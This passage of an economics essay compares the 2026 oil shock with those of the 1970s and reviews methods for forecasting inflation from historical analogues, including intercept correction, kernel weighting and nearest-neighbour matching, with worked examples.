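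Comparisons between states support this explanation. A year after such a shock, employment growth is about 1.7 percentage points higher in Texas than in a state with average oil production, and 0.4 points lower in Massachusetts. These comparisons measure only differences between states, so they cannot show that the gains and losses cancel out nationally.

Becoming an oil exporter makes a 1970s-style recession less likely, but it may make the inflation after an oil shock slightly more persistent. If jobs hold up, there is less of a slowdown to bring other prices down. Consistent with this, the response of core inflation (which excludes food and energy) to oil shocks was weakest between 1995 and 2010 and has since grown modestly.

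A study summarized in the University of Erfurt's *New working paper* found that the dollar used to fall on news of lower oil supply but now rises. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper for Americans, which should offset some of the inflation.

### Wages

Wage indexation is a law or contract that raises pay automatically with prices. Strong unions can have a similar effect by bargaining. Suppose expensive oil directly adds 1.5 points to inflation in the first year. Each year, workers win raises that make up a fraction λ of the previous year's extra inflation, and firms pass on the full cost. The extra inflation is then 1.5, 1.5λ, 1.5λ² and so on, and prices end up higher by

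1.5/(1 − λ) percent

| λ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total rise in prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.5% |

Here λ has the same effect as the persistence coefficient ρ. At λ = 1, as with full indexation, the extra inflation never fades unless something else stops it, such as a central bank restraining demand.

Smith (2026), in *THINK Ahead*, a commentary for the Dutch bank ING, reports that union membership has fallen from 35 to 15 percent since 1980, and that wage indexation and strikes are less common. Strikes have become somewhat more frequent since 2020. Overall, these changes point to a lower λ than in the 1970s, but λ also depends on how easily workers can find other jobs. Smith notes that firms were desperate for workers when the 2022 energy shock hit, but not in 2026.

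### Central bank doctrine and expectations

Nelson examined what American and British policymakers said in public during the 1970s and concluded that they wanted low inflation but did not believe that restraining demand would produce it. They relied instead on incomes policy, meaning administrative, industrial and tax measures aimed directly at prices and costs. Because they expected these measures to control inflation, they unintentionally made monetary policy too loose. Nelson therefore rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly accepted inflation in exchange for lower unemployment.

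In the relation Blanchard used against the monetary account of the 1970s, the parameter *a* measures how strongly high unemployment holds inflation down. A policymaker who thinks *a* is close to zero will expect a recession to do harm without lowering inflation. If *a* is actually well above zero, that policymaker will let inflation build up.

If policymakers had chosen inflation deliberately in the 1970s, a government under enough pressure might make the same choice again. But if they misunderstood inflation, the decade is a poor guide to central banks that no longer share the misunderstanding. Nelson concluded in May 2022 that modern policy was in a good position to prevent a repeat of the 1970s. Nelson works for the Federal Reserve, which could bias the analysis, but the evidence is mostly public statements that others can check.

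Inflation fell over the next two years, but better doctrine does not guarantee a prompt response. The Fed did not start raising interest rates until ten months after inflation reached 5 percent.

Ha, Kose and Ohnsorge add in a 2022 VoxEU article that central banks in the 1970s had several competing goals, including output and employment, and did not notice that their economies' potential growth had slowed. Most rich countries now have an explicit inflation target. They also note that the inflation-adjusted oil price in early 2022 was about two thirds of its 1980 level.

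They also wrote that price rises were still concentrated in a few sectors, unlike in 1979–80, though with signs of broadening. This difference was less certain, because Krugman had already seen broad increases the previous November.

Public trust in an inflation target also lowers λ. Central banks can then "look through" the shock, leaving interest rates alone while the direct effect passes. But that trust can weaken, and Ha, Kose and Ohnsorge warned that repeated shocks might eventually convince people that high inflation was normal.

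By the spring of 2026, American inflation had been above the Fed's target for more than five years. Commerzbank's economists, quoted by the broker TMGM, argued that the Fed might no longer be able to look through another shock. Adults in 1973 had also lived through several years of rising inflation, so in this respect 2026 resembles 1973 more than 2021 did.

### A change in the price index

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also changed how it measures inflation. Until 1983, the main consumer price index counted house prices and mortgage interest as part of the cost of owning a home. The Bureau now estimates what owners would pay to rent their own homes, and it has not revised the older figures.

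The old method counted mortgage interest in the price index, so raising interest rates pushed measured inflation up. As an invented example, if mortgage interest made up 8 percent of the index and higher rates raised those payments by 25 percent, measured inflation would rise by 2 percentage points, even if rents stayed the same. Falling rates had the opposite effect. Official figures therefore exaggerate how high inflation peaked around 1980 and how fast it then fell.

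*Comparing Past and Present Inflation* (Bolhuis, Cramer and Summers, 2022) recalculates older inflation figures with the modern treatment of housing. Core inflation fell by 11 percentage points during the Volcker disinflation on the official measure, but by only 5 on the recalculated one. A forecaster who relies on the official figures will therefore think the episodes that peaked in 1980 and 2022 were less alike than they really were, and will overestimate how quickly high interest rates bring inflation down.

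The Boston Fed's estimates use the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, which has long valued owners' housing at what it would rent for, so this problem does not explain the decline in those estimates.

### The size of the 2026 oil shock

On 28 February 2026, war broke out between the United States and Iran, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. Kilian and colleagues estimate the loss at 15 percent of world oil supply, more than twice the peak loss of 1973. The outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war in 1980 removed 4 percent.

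The price increase was less extreme. The inflation-adjusted monthly average price of American crude rose 54 percent, from $65 a barrel in February to almost $100 in May. To exclude ordinary fluctuations, the Boston Fed counts only the part of a rise that exceeds the highest price of the previous 12 months. By that measure, the shock was 33 percent, about half the size of those of 1973–74 or 1978–80 and between those of 1990–91 and 2022. *Oil shock nicked US GDP but resilience was the message* (Schneider, 2026) reports that daily prices peaked above $120.

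The 2026 shock is therefore the largest on record by barrels lost, but a middling one by price. Price is the better measure for an inflation forecast because it is what buyers pay, but it doesn't explain why such a large loss of supply had such a limited effect.

New American drilling was not the reason, since Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity*, found that American producers barely increased output within a quarter. Their finding also supports Kilian's earlier assumption that oil supply does not respond to price within a month. Brooks (2026), in *Denouement to the Latest Oil Price Scare*, credits flexible demand, large stockpiles in China and Japan, and buyers such as South Korea that switched to Canadian oil. In March, when others were talking about $150 or $200 a barrel, Brooks had predicted a peak of $125, using academic estimates of how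 demand responds to price.

The origin of the shock may also have been new, because oil was trapped behind a blocked strait rather than producers pumping less. *Dire straits* (Anderl and Nava, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, used ship-tracking data to separate transport disruptions from other oil shocks and followed inflation in 50 economies. A typical disruption (one standard deviation) raised overall inflation by up to 0.45 points and core inflation by up to 0.3. Ordinary oil shocks had effects of similar size, but those faded within two years. The effects of transport disruptions were still near their peak at that point.

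If that is right, neither 1973 nor 1979 is a close match. The estimate needs caution, however. Anderl and Nava used the 2026 closure to help identify a transport shock, but only nine months had passed since then, so their findings about the second year must come from earlier and smaller disruptions, such as the attacks on Red Sea shipping from late 2023. The effects also fell mainly on European importers, not on oil exporters.

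### What forecasters expected

Most of the American forecasts compared the shock with an earlier one and predicted milder effects. In a March commentary reposted by EnergyNow (2026), Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle used 2007–08 as the analogue, when high energy prices reduced American GDP by more than 1 percent. Thomas expected less damage this time because domestic energy revenue would offset the cost of gasoline. The consulting firm RSM cut its growth forecast in April but did not expect a recession.

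| Forecaster | Comparison | Expected effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| RSM, April | None | Growth of 1.7 percent in 2026, down from 2.4 |
| Smith, May | 1970s | No repeat of that decade's inflation |
| Boston Fed | 1973–74, 1978–80, 1990–91, 2022 | About 1.5 points more inflation over 12 months, little effect on jobs |
| Kilian and colleagues | 1980 | Growth 0.3 points lower at an annual rate |
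| Chicago Fed, July | 1979–80 | Growth 0.8 to 1.7 points lower in 2026, inflation initially about 1 point higher |

Kilian and colleagues simulated the same shock in two different economies, whereas the Chicago economists simulated two different shocks in the same economy, with today's oil use and a central bank that responds to inflation. The Chicago economists found that the 1979–80 shock would have lowered output by about 5 percent at its worst, compared with 0.8 percent for the 2026 shock if oil prices fell back early. The difference comes entirely from the size of the price rises and how long people expected them to last.

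Even the 1979–80 oil shock added only about 2.4 percentage points to inflation in this model, while official inflation rose by 5.7 points between December 1978 and its peak. Some of the difference comes from the way official inflation then treated housing, and some probably comes from wages and policy, which the model does not reproduce. A forecaster who attributed the whole increase to oil would greatly overestimate the effect of another oil shock on inflation.

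The two models also give different estimates for 2026. The Chicago estimate is larger mainly because firms in its model cut investment when energy is expensive. It excludes household gasoline use and wider supply-chain problems, and including either would have made the estimated loss larger.

### Inflation, wages and policy by November 2026

Consumer prices rose 0.87 percent in March, according to *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026). A June agreement between the United States and Iran partly reopened the strait, oil fell almost to its pre-war price, and consumer prices dropped 0.42 percent that month. In September an attack on the East-West pipeline sent oil back above $100, and consumer prices rose 0.65 percent. Oil prices had followed the Chicago Fed's optimistic scenario, in which they kept falling, for less than three months.

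In October prices rose another 0.4 percent, and core prices rose 0.3 percent. There is no 12-month rate for October because a government shutdown had stopped data collection a year earlier (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026). The latest 12-month rate is 3.7 percent, for September (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026). On the PCE index, inflation rose from 2.9 percent in February to 3.8 percent in April and was 3.6 percent in September.

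A longer comparison avoids the missing month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* gives a total equivalent to 4.1 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, prices would have risen by 10.4 percent. Most of the difference arose before the war.

MarketWatch's *Falling wages, soaring energy prices and inflation* (2026) reports that average hourly earnings rose 3 percent over the year to September, less than prices, and compares this to the 1970s, when real wages fell by 7 percent. The comparison is fair for workers, but lagging wages are evidence against persistent inflation, because pay that trails prices is not yet pushing them up. Workers may still seek raises later to catch up.

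The Fed responded to the shock by raising its policy rate a quarter point in September, but left the rate unchanged in October. PCE inflation had risen by 0.7 points since February, so the increase alone was too small to keep the real interest rate from falling. In the Chicago Fed's model, interest rates rise by more than a point by the second quarter. If the Fed raises rates by less than that, inflation could last longer than the model predicts.

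Growth slowed without collapsing. RSM puts growth at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the first half of the year, 0.9 points below the firm's pre-war forecast for 2026. That gap is closer to the Chicago estimate than to the Dallas one, although other things also affected growth. Exporting oil can't be the whole reason for this resilience, because *Oil importers less vulnerable to supply shocks than expected* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that importers also coped better than expected.

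### Arguments over the 1970s comparison

Part of the case for the comparison is that inflation seems to have followed a similar path in both periods. It surged, fell without fully returning to normal, and rose again after a crisis in Iran. Smith rejects the comparison overall but accepts one similarity, that in both periods American government spending helped drive the first wave of inflation and governments then did little to restore fiscal discipline before the second.

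The Roosevelt Institute's *The Economy Doesn’t Have the Room to Absorb This Oil Shock* argues that a year of policies that raised costs and slowed hiring had already used up much of the economy's buffer. Blanchard and Galí attributed the mild effects of the 2000s oil shocks partly to good luck, and the economy had less of it in 2026.

On the other hand, the price shock is smaller now, unions are weaker, indexation is less common and the central bank accepts responsibility for inflation. Consumer price inflation was already 9.0 percent in December 1978, just before the second oil shock, while PCE inflation was 2.9 percent in February 2026. Inflation now looks more like it did at the start of 1973, when it was 3.7 percent but climbing quickly.

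Brooks also argues against a lasting surge in EconoTimes' *Brooks Says Economic Slack Makes a Renewed Inflation Scare Unlikely* (2026), saying that output in the United States and other large economies is below its pre-pandemic trend, so weak demand should keep oil costs from spreading. The same reasoning would have failed in the autumn of 2021, when American output was also below its expected path but inflation kept rising. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 when analysts had expected 65,000, which is not an obvious sign of weak demand.

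On balance, the differences in wages and monetary policy are the strongest reasons to doubt a repeat of the 1970s, because they directly affect whether inflation lasts. The country's new status as an oil exporter, which commentators mention at least as often, is mainly a reason to expect a milder recession. The evidence on wages is favourable so far, but the evidence on policy is mixed, since it includes one small interest rate rise after five years of inflation above target.

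Several of the forecasts cannot be judged yet. The Boston Fed's estimate covers the 12 months after the shock, which run into the spring of 2027. Oil prices were also still changing in November, when gasoline fell to $3.98 a gallon from $4.37 a month earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Rises 0.4% in October as Average Gas Drops Below $4* (2026). If transport disruptions keep inflation high for as long as Anderl and Nava estimate, the difference from an ordinary oil shock will not be clear until early 2028.

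## Turning an analogue into a numerical forecast

A forecaster who had chosen the 1970s as the analogue in December 2020 could still derive several different forecasts for 2021 from it. American consumer prices rose 9.0 percent in the 12 months to December 1978, so copying that year gives about 9 percent. But a statistical model fitted in early 1978 would already have predicted fairly high inflation, and its forecasts would have been too low by only 3.3 percentage points on average. Adding that error to the ordinary forecast of 3.5 percent for 2021 gives 6.8 percent.

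Forecasters can borrow four things from an analogue:

| Borrowed | What the forecaster does | What must be alike in the two episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The path | Copies what happened next, usually after rescaling it | The course of inflation |
| Forecast errors | Adds the model's past misses to today's forecast | The size of the surprise |
| Model coefficients | Fits the model only to the analogue window | The usual level of inflation and its persistence |
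| Extra weight | Fits the model to all months but counts similar ones more | The link between the measure of similarity and inflation |

### Copying the path

The past episode usually started from a different level and had larger or smaller swings, so forecasters rescale its path before copying it. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018), an entry in a forecasting competition, describes one procedure:

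1. Take the most recent stretch of the series.
2. Calculate its correlation with every past stretch of the same length, in every available series.
3. If the best correlation is strong enough, take the values that followed that stretch and rescale them. Otherwise, keep the ordinary forecast.

The rescaled forecast is

(z − z̄) × (σₓ/σ_z) + x̄

where z is a value that followed the matching stretch, z̄ and σ_z are that stretch's average and standard deviation, and x̄ and σₓ are those of the recent stretch. Suppose inflation has recently averaged 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the matching stretch it averaged 6 percent with a standard deviation of 2, and then rose to 10. The forecast is (10 − 6) × 1/2 + 2, or 4 percent. Rescaling makes the two episodes comparable, but it also assumes that today's inflation will stay on a smaller scale, which may be the very thing in doubt.

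Relying on a single match also reduces accuracy. Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2019), in *Déjà vu*, forecast 3,830 series from earlier forecasting competitions by searching for similar ones among 95,000 others. They removed seasonal patterns, smoothed out noise, divided each series by its latest value and took the median of what followed in the closest matches. The average error was about 15 percent lower with 500 matches than with one. An inflation forecaster with six American episodes has too few to average out the peculiarities of each in this way.

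### Adding past forecast errors

Forecasters have long adjusted their models' forecasts by hand, a practice known as intercept correction. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry analysed it in the 1990s and found that forecasts usually fail after a sudden change in the economy because the average level of the series has shifted. A forecaster can offset this by adding a constant to the forecast, even without knowing what caused the shift. The constant is usually the latest forecast error. If a model predicted 3 percent inflation and the outcome was 5 percent, the forecaster adds 2 percentage points to the next forecast.

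That version could not have helped in December 2020, because the shift had not yet produced any errors. An analogue can supply them instead:

1. Choose a date τ in the past episode that corresponds to today's forecast date, T.
2. Fit the model to data up to τ and forecast the following months.
3. Subtract each forecast from the outcome, which gives one error for each horizon h.
4. Fit the same kind of model to data up to T, and add the matching error to each new forecast.

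In symbols, with ŷ for the model's forecast and y for the outcome,

corrected forecast for T + h = ŷ(T + h) + [y(τ + h) − ŷ(τ + h)]

The past errors contain random variation as well as the bias that the forecaster wants to correct. Suppose the ordinary forecast is too low by b on average, and that random monthly variation has a standard deviation of σ. The forecast's mean squared error is then b² + σ². If the borrowed error contains exactly the right bias, the correction removes b but adds the random variation of the past episode, which gives

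σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The correction therefore improves a monthly forecast only if the bias b is larger than σ. If there was no bias, the correction doubles the mean squared error. Using the average of N independent past errors instead lowers the mean squared error of the corrected forecast to σ²(1 + 1/N).

### Refitting the model and reweighting the past

Another approach is to fit the model to the analogue window alone and start the new forecast from the latest data. The forecast then moves from today's inflation toward the average level of the past episode, at that episode's typical speed. It doesn't copy the episode's monthly ups and downs.

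An analogue window treats every month inside it as fully relevant and every month outside it as irrelevant. Kernel weighting replaces this sharp boundary with gradual weights. Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020), in *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, let the weights depend on a "trigger" variable z, such as the oil price. With the common bell-shaped kernel, the weight on month t is proportional to

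exp(−uₜ²/2), where uₜ = (zₜ − z_T)/b

Here b is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls as conditions become less similar. (It is unrelated to the bias b above.) The model's coefficients are then

β̂ = (Σ wₜxₜ₋₁′xₜ₋₁)⁻¹ (Σ wₜxₜ₋₁′yₜ)

where w is the weight, y is the variable to be forecast and x contains its predictors. This is ordinary least squares, except that each month counts in proportion to its weight.

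If the model contains only a constant, the formula reduces to a weighted average. Suppose oil prices are rising at 40 percent a year and the bandwidth is 20 points. In three past months, oil prices were rising at 40, 20 and 0 percent, and inflation was 9, 6 and 3 percent. The weights are proportional to 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so the inflation forecast is 7.5 percent, compared with a plain average of 6. A very wide bandwidth would bring the forecast close to 6, and a very narrow one would base it almost entirely on the first month.

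Marcellino and colleagues tried several triggers on 13 monthly American series, including consumer prices. They used oil prices to represent outside shocks, the Federal Reserve's policy rate for monetary policy, and housing starts as an early sign of economic conditions. They report that the approach generally compared well with other ways of letting coefficients change, especially in crises. If the trigger is the date, the method gives more weight to recent months, as many ordinary forecasting methods do.

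### Searching for the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods search the record for stretches that resemble the latest one. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, combined this search with intercept correction. Their forecast is

ŷ(T + 1) + average of [y(τ + 1) − ŷ(τ + 1)] over the m closest matches

where each τ is the last month of a matching stretch. To measure closeness, they squared the difference between corresponding months and gave the latest month a weight of 1, the one before it 1/2, the one before that 1/3, and so on.

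The result depends on whether the forecaster compares levels or movements. Suppose inflation over the last three months was 2, 4 and 6 percent. One past stretch was 3, 4 and 5 percent, and another was 7, 9 and 11. The first is much closer by level, with a distance of 1.3 compared with 45.8 for the second. But if the forecaster first subtracts each stretch's own average, the second matches perfectly, because inflation rose by the same steps. Comparing movements lets the forecaster learn from the 1970s while current inflation is still low, but it ignores the possibility that inflation behaves differently at high levels.

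For each forecast, Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong used the number and length of matches that had forecast best until then. The method did particularly well in the 2007–09 recession, when most of the matches for industrial production and inflation came from around 1980. It did not help with hourly earnings, which showed no consistent patterns to match. The journal version, *Macroeconomic forecasting in times of crises* (2023), reports gains over several kinds of competing forecast for 1999–2015, using only the data available at each forecast date.

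Newer methods compare many features at once. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) describes a kernel that compares dates by a few common factors estimated from a large set of economic series. In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched for past days with similar news and similar inflation, unemployment, growth and interest rates, and used those days to predict share prices. They delayed each economic series by its usual publication lag, as any search of this kind should. Their method was the only one of five to make money on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024, but results for two shares in one year are very little evidence.

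Researchers can also work backwards from a machine-learning forecast to find which past periods influenced it most. *LGB+* (2026) does this for American unemployment in June 2009. The forecast, which was close to the outcome, drew on past recessions but gave the most weight to the preceding year, when unemployment was already rising fast.

### The 2008 crisis as a guide to the Covid recession

In *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020) used the 2008 financial crisis to correct forecasts of GDP during the pandemic. They accepted that the two recessions had different causes, but argued that the analogue was justified because both had exceptionally large shocks, a jump in uncertainty, and interest rates close to zero, which left central banks less room to help.

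They forecast from the end of April 2020, when they had GDP figures up to the end of 2019 and monthly indicators up to March. To recreate that position in 2008, they used GDP figures up to the second quarter and monthly indicators up to September. Industrial production had just fallen by 4.4 percent in a month, compared with 5.6 percent in March 2020. They recorded the errors each model would have made from the third quarter of 2008 onward, and added them to the same model's forecasts from the first quarter of 2020.

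The models were also refitted to data from around the crisis. The table shows the forecasts of annualized GDP growth for the first quarter of 2020. Each row averages the forecasts of several models that use the same monthly indicator. The first official estimate was −4.8 percent.

| Monthly indicator | Unadjusted | With errors from 2008 | Refitted to 2008–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
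| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Corporate bond spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Stock market volatility | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Purchasing managers' survey | 2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Average miss | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Both adjustments helped on average, but intercept correction made the forecast from industrial production worse. In 2008, several models using that indicator predicted too steep a fall for the first quarter of the exercise, so the correction raised the forecast for 2020 when it needed to go lower. A past error depends on the model and indicator as well as the crisis.

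Foroni and colleagues also applied the correction to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It changed the median forecast for the first quarter from 1.7 percent growth to a 1.7 percent fall, and for the second quarter from 2.1 percent growth to a 7.4 percent fall. The changes were in the right direction, but GDP fell at an annual rate of about 30 percent in the second quarter.

The correction was much less successful for the recovery. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists wrote that, with the correction, American GDP might not return to its pre-pandemic level even by the end of 2022. It returned to that level by the middle of 2021. For 2021 as a whole, the median forecast was 2.1 percent growth with the correction and 2.9 percent without it. Actual growth was about 6 percent.

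The unadjusted models predicted an early recovery, but this is only weak evidence in their favour because they had also missed most of the collapse. Still, the episode shows why a forecaster may need to stop applying the 2008 errors partway through the forecast. The size of the shock made 2008 a useful guide to the fall in output, but the recovery depended more on the cause of the recession and the government response, which differed between the two episodes.

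### The 1970s as a guide to 2021

Stevanović applied the same ideas to American inflation, with December 2020 as the forecast date. He started from the simple equation that forecast 3.52 percent for 2021, and adjusted it in four ways:

- Intercept correction added the errors that the same kind of equation would have made from February 1978 to January 1979, after fitting it to data up to January 1978.
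- An averaged version used an equation fitted to data from before the first oil shock. It made forecasts from each of the 96 months between January 1973 and December 1980, and averaged the errors at each horizon.
- Re-estimation fitted the equation only to 1973–80.
- Kernel weighting gave more weight to months in which the oil price was growing at a similar rate to December 2020.

He compared them with the unadjusted equation and with models that adapt to new data. The last column below, calculated from his monthly figures, shows the average size of the forecast errors, regardless of direction.

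| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average monthly miss, points |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| Averaged intercept correction | 5.00% | 2.6 |
| Re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19% | 2.1 |
| Kernel weighting | 7.82% | 1.9 |
| Unadjusted equation | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Switching between two inflation states | 3.29% | 3.8 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.73% | 5.3 |
| Five machine-learning methods, average | 3.00% | 4.2 |
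| *Actual inflation* | *6.93%* | |

All four adjusted forecasts were closer to the outcome than any of the others, both for the year and month by month. The averaged correction was the smallest because its 96 starting dates include times when inflation was about to fall, and the errors from those dates partly cancelled the rest.

The machine-learning methods used far more data but forecast the wrong direction for inflation. Their average forecast fell from 4.65 percent for January to 2.07 percent for December, while actual inflation rose from 2.94 to 8.26 percent. Stevanović used three kinds of penalized regression, a random forest and a neural network, so the result does not depend on one technique.

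Updating with new data as it arrived would have helped some of the adaptive models, but not enough. When Stevanović updated the model with drifting coefficients every month and used it to forecast only the next month, its average forecast rose to 4.88 percent. Kernel weighting became unstable when he repeated it during 2021, because oil price growth changes sharply from month to month, which changed the set of similar months too.

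### What the annual averages hide

Intercept correction missed the average for 2021 by only 0.10 points, yet it was the least accurate of the four adjustments month by month. The table shows how this happened in five of the months. The borrowed errors are in percentage points, and all other figures are annualized percentages.

| Month | Unadjusted forecast | Borrowed error | Corrected forecast | Actual inflation |
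|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.43 | +1.41 (February 1978) | 4.84 | 2.94 |
| June 2021 | 3.52 | +1.23 (July 1978) | 4.75 | 10.11 |
| August 2021 | 3.55 | +4.73 (September 1978) | 8.28 | 3.41 |
| October 2021 | 3.57 | +1.08 (November 1978) | 4.65 | 11.51 |
| December 2021 | 3.58 | +6.22 (January 1979) | 9.80 | 8.26 |

The corrected forecast was too high in six months of the year and too low in the other six, by nearly equal amounts in total. Forecasting 6.83 percent for every month would have reduced the average monthly miss from 2.8 percentage points to 2.3. The 1978 errors were useful for predicting the level of inflation in 2021, but copying their monthly pattern made the forecast worse.

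Random variation again limits how much the correction helps. Monthly inflation in 2021 had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points around its average, and the unadjusted forecast was 3.4 points too low. Because the bias was only somewhat larger than the monthly variation, even a perfect estimate of the bias from a single year of errors would have improved monthly accuracy only modestly. Over a whole year, most of the random variation averages out and the correction looks much better.

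Stevanović defends judging the forecasts by the annual average, arguing that the important question at the start of 2021 was whether inflation would be high that year. That is reasonable, and all four methods pointed toward high inflation. But it does not justify treating a miss of 0.10 points as a measure of precision. Re-estimation and kernel weighting missed the annual average by more, 0.74 and 0.89 points, but their forecasts matched the course of the year better because they rose steadily.

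### Forecasting beyond the first year

A steadily rising forecast can become a serious problem if the forecaster extends it. The equation's long-run mean, α/(1 − ρ), is the level at which its forecasts settle. The published coefficients give:

| | α | ρ | Long-run inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample, 1960–2020 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 3.5% |
| Re-estimated on 1973–80 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 8.3% |
| Kernel weighting | 0.98 | 0.93 | 14% |

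These figures are rough because the coefficients are rounded. The monthly forecasts suggest slightly higher levels for the two adjusted versions, around 9 and 15 percent. Either way, the kernel forecast was heading for a permanent inflation rate about as high as the March 1980 peak.

Stevanović stopped at December 2021. Running the same equations further, without any new data, gives the following forecasts:

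| | Unadjusted | Re-estimated | Kernel | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to June 2022 | 3.6% | 7% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 12 months to June 2023 | 3.5% | 8% | 12% | 3.0% |

The kernel forecast was the best of the three for the first of these periods and by far the worst for the second. The unadjusted forecast, which was far off in 2021, missed by only half a point in the second period.

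An equation fitted to a period of high inflation treats that period's average as normal. It doesn't allow for oil prices falling or the central bank changing policy, so its forecasts never leave the high-inflation regime. Intercept correction has a similar weakness, because extending it through 2022 would mean using errors from 1979 and early 1980, which include the effects of the Iranian revolution. Nothing about the economy in December 2020 implied that a second oil shock would arrive on the same schedule.

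The kernel's long-run figure is also very uncertain. Stevanović used a bandwidth of about 23 percentage points of annualized oil-price growth. A month whose growth differed from December 2020 by that amount received 61 percent of the full weight, and one that differed by twice as much received 14 percent. With these weights, the estimate had only as much information as about 33 equally weighted months, close to the minimum of 30 that he had set. The rough formula for the standard error of ρ then gives a range from 0.80 to above 1 around the estimate of 0.93. If ρ is 0.80, half of a shock fades in about three months, but if it is 1 or more, inflation never returns to any fixed level.

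### Results for other prices

Stevanović repeated the exercise for eight other American price indices, using the same analogue windows and forecast date. The figures are average annualized inflation for 2021, in percent.

| Index | Actual | Unadjusted | Intercept correction | Re-estimated | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consumption expenditures | 5.96 | 2.72 | 4.47 | 7.38 | 3.19 |
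| Core consumer prices | 5.34 | 2.18 | 5.05 | 5.31 | 2.21 |
| Producer prices: finished goods | 12.22 | 3.42 | 6.97 | 12.06 | 4.55 |
| Finished consumer goods | 14.36 | 3.85 | 8.37 | 14.87 | 4.96 |
| Processed intermediate goods | 22.00 | 5.86 | 9.04 | 13.27 | 25.40 |
| Unprocessed intermediate goods | 33.45 | 4.63 | 18.43 | 20.27 | 39.57 |
| All commodities | 18.54 | 4.24 | 8.53 | 13.98 | 23.39 |
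| Nonferrous metals | 22.01 | 8.74 | 24.83 | 32.07 | 9.89 |

Re-estimation came closest for five of the eight, kernel weighting for the two kinds of intermediate goods, and intercept correction for metals. Stevanović writes that kernel weighting came closest for three, but in his own figures intercept correction came closest for metals. However, re-estimation overshot metals by 10 points, a larger error than either adaptive model's.

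The results support the choice of the 1970s, but less strongly than eight independent successes would, because all eight indices cover the same year and shock. Some also overlap, since finished consumer goods are part of finished goods.

Kernel weighting failed on core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy. It forecast core inflation of 2.21 percent, almost the same as the unadjusted forecast, but the actual rate was 5.34 percent. A likely reason is that oil prices have often risen quickly without much effect on other prices, as in the 2000s. Weighting months by oil price growth picks out periods when energy costs were rising, but not necessarily periods when inflation was spreading through the economy.

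The two consumer price forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Food and energy make up about a fifth of the consumer price index, so overall inflation of 7.82 percent with core inflation of 2.21 percent would require food and energy prices to rise by about 30 percent. The actual figures for 2021 imply a rise of about 13 percent. The kernel forecast was therefore fairly close on overall inflation but overstated the contribution of food and energy, which would matter to a central bank deciding whether to ignore an oil shock. A forecaster can catch this kind of mistake before the outcome is known by checking whether the forecasts for the parts agree with the forecast for the whole.

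### Putting a range around the forecast

A forecast from an analogue is uncertain mainly because inflation may vary even if the analogue is right, and because the analogue may be wrong. Running several methods on the same episode deals only with the choice of method. Stevanović's four adjusted forecasts average 6.5 percent, but all four would probably have been too high if 2021 had turned out to be a normal year.

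Agreement between corrected forecasts can therefore be misleading. After Foroni and colleagues added the 2008 errors to their forecasts from different models and indicators, a single common pattern could explain more than 94 percent of the variation, up from 65 percent. The forecasts had become more alike because they now shared an analogue, and many of them later misjudged the recovery in the same way.

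Using several analogues, and keeping some weight on the ordinary model, gives a more honest range. If source j forecasts fⱼ, has a standard deviation of sⱼ and receives weight wⱼ, with weights that add up to 1, the combined forecast and its variance are

f̄ = Σ wⱼfⱼ and variance = Σ wⱼ[sⱼ² + (fⱼ − f̄)²]

The second term in the brackets is the disagreement between the sources. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight of 0.5 to the ordinary forecast of 3.5 percent, 0.3 to a forecast of 6.2 percent based on the 1970s, and 0.2 to an invented forecast of 8 percent based on a postwar demand boom. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined forecast is 5.2 percent with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about twice that of each separate forecast. The forecaster should probably publish the three cases as well, because inflation near 5.2 percent may be less likely than inflation near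 3.5 percent.

The weights are judgements about how likely each account of the present is to be correct. A forecaster could also start with equal weights, since there are too few inflation episodes to estimate better weights.

Some evidence supports keeping the ordinary model. Kang and colleagues tested an equal mix of the similarity forecast and exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent data more weight. The mix ranked first for every type of data and length of record. The tests covered thousands of mostly ordinary series, so they do not show that equal weights are right in a crisis.

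The spread of outcomes among similar cases is usually too narrow to use as a forecast range, because the forecaster selected those cases for being alike. Kang and colleagues widened their ranges by a factor that had worked on earlier data, but ranges meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes still contained only 88.7 percent for yearly series and 90.5 percent for monthly ones. Combining the forecasts with exponential smoothing raised coverage to 89.6 and 93.1 percent.

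A forecaster could also get a range from Stevanović's averaged correction by keeping all 96 sets of errors instead of only their average. But the sets come from overlapping periods within about nine years, and two oil shocks dominate them, so they contain much less information than 96 separate episodes would.

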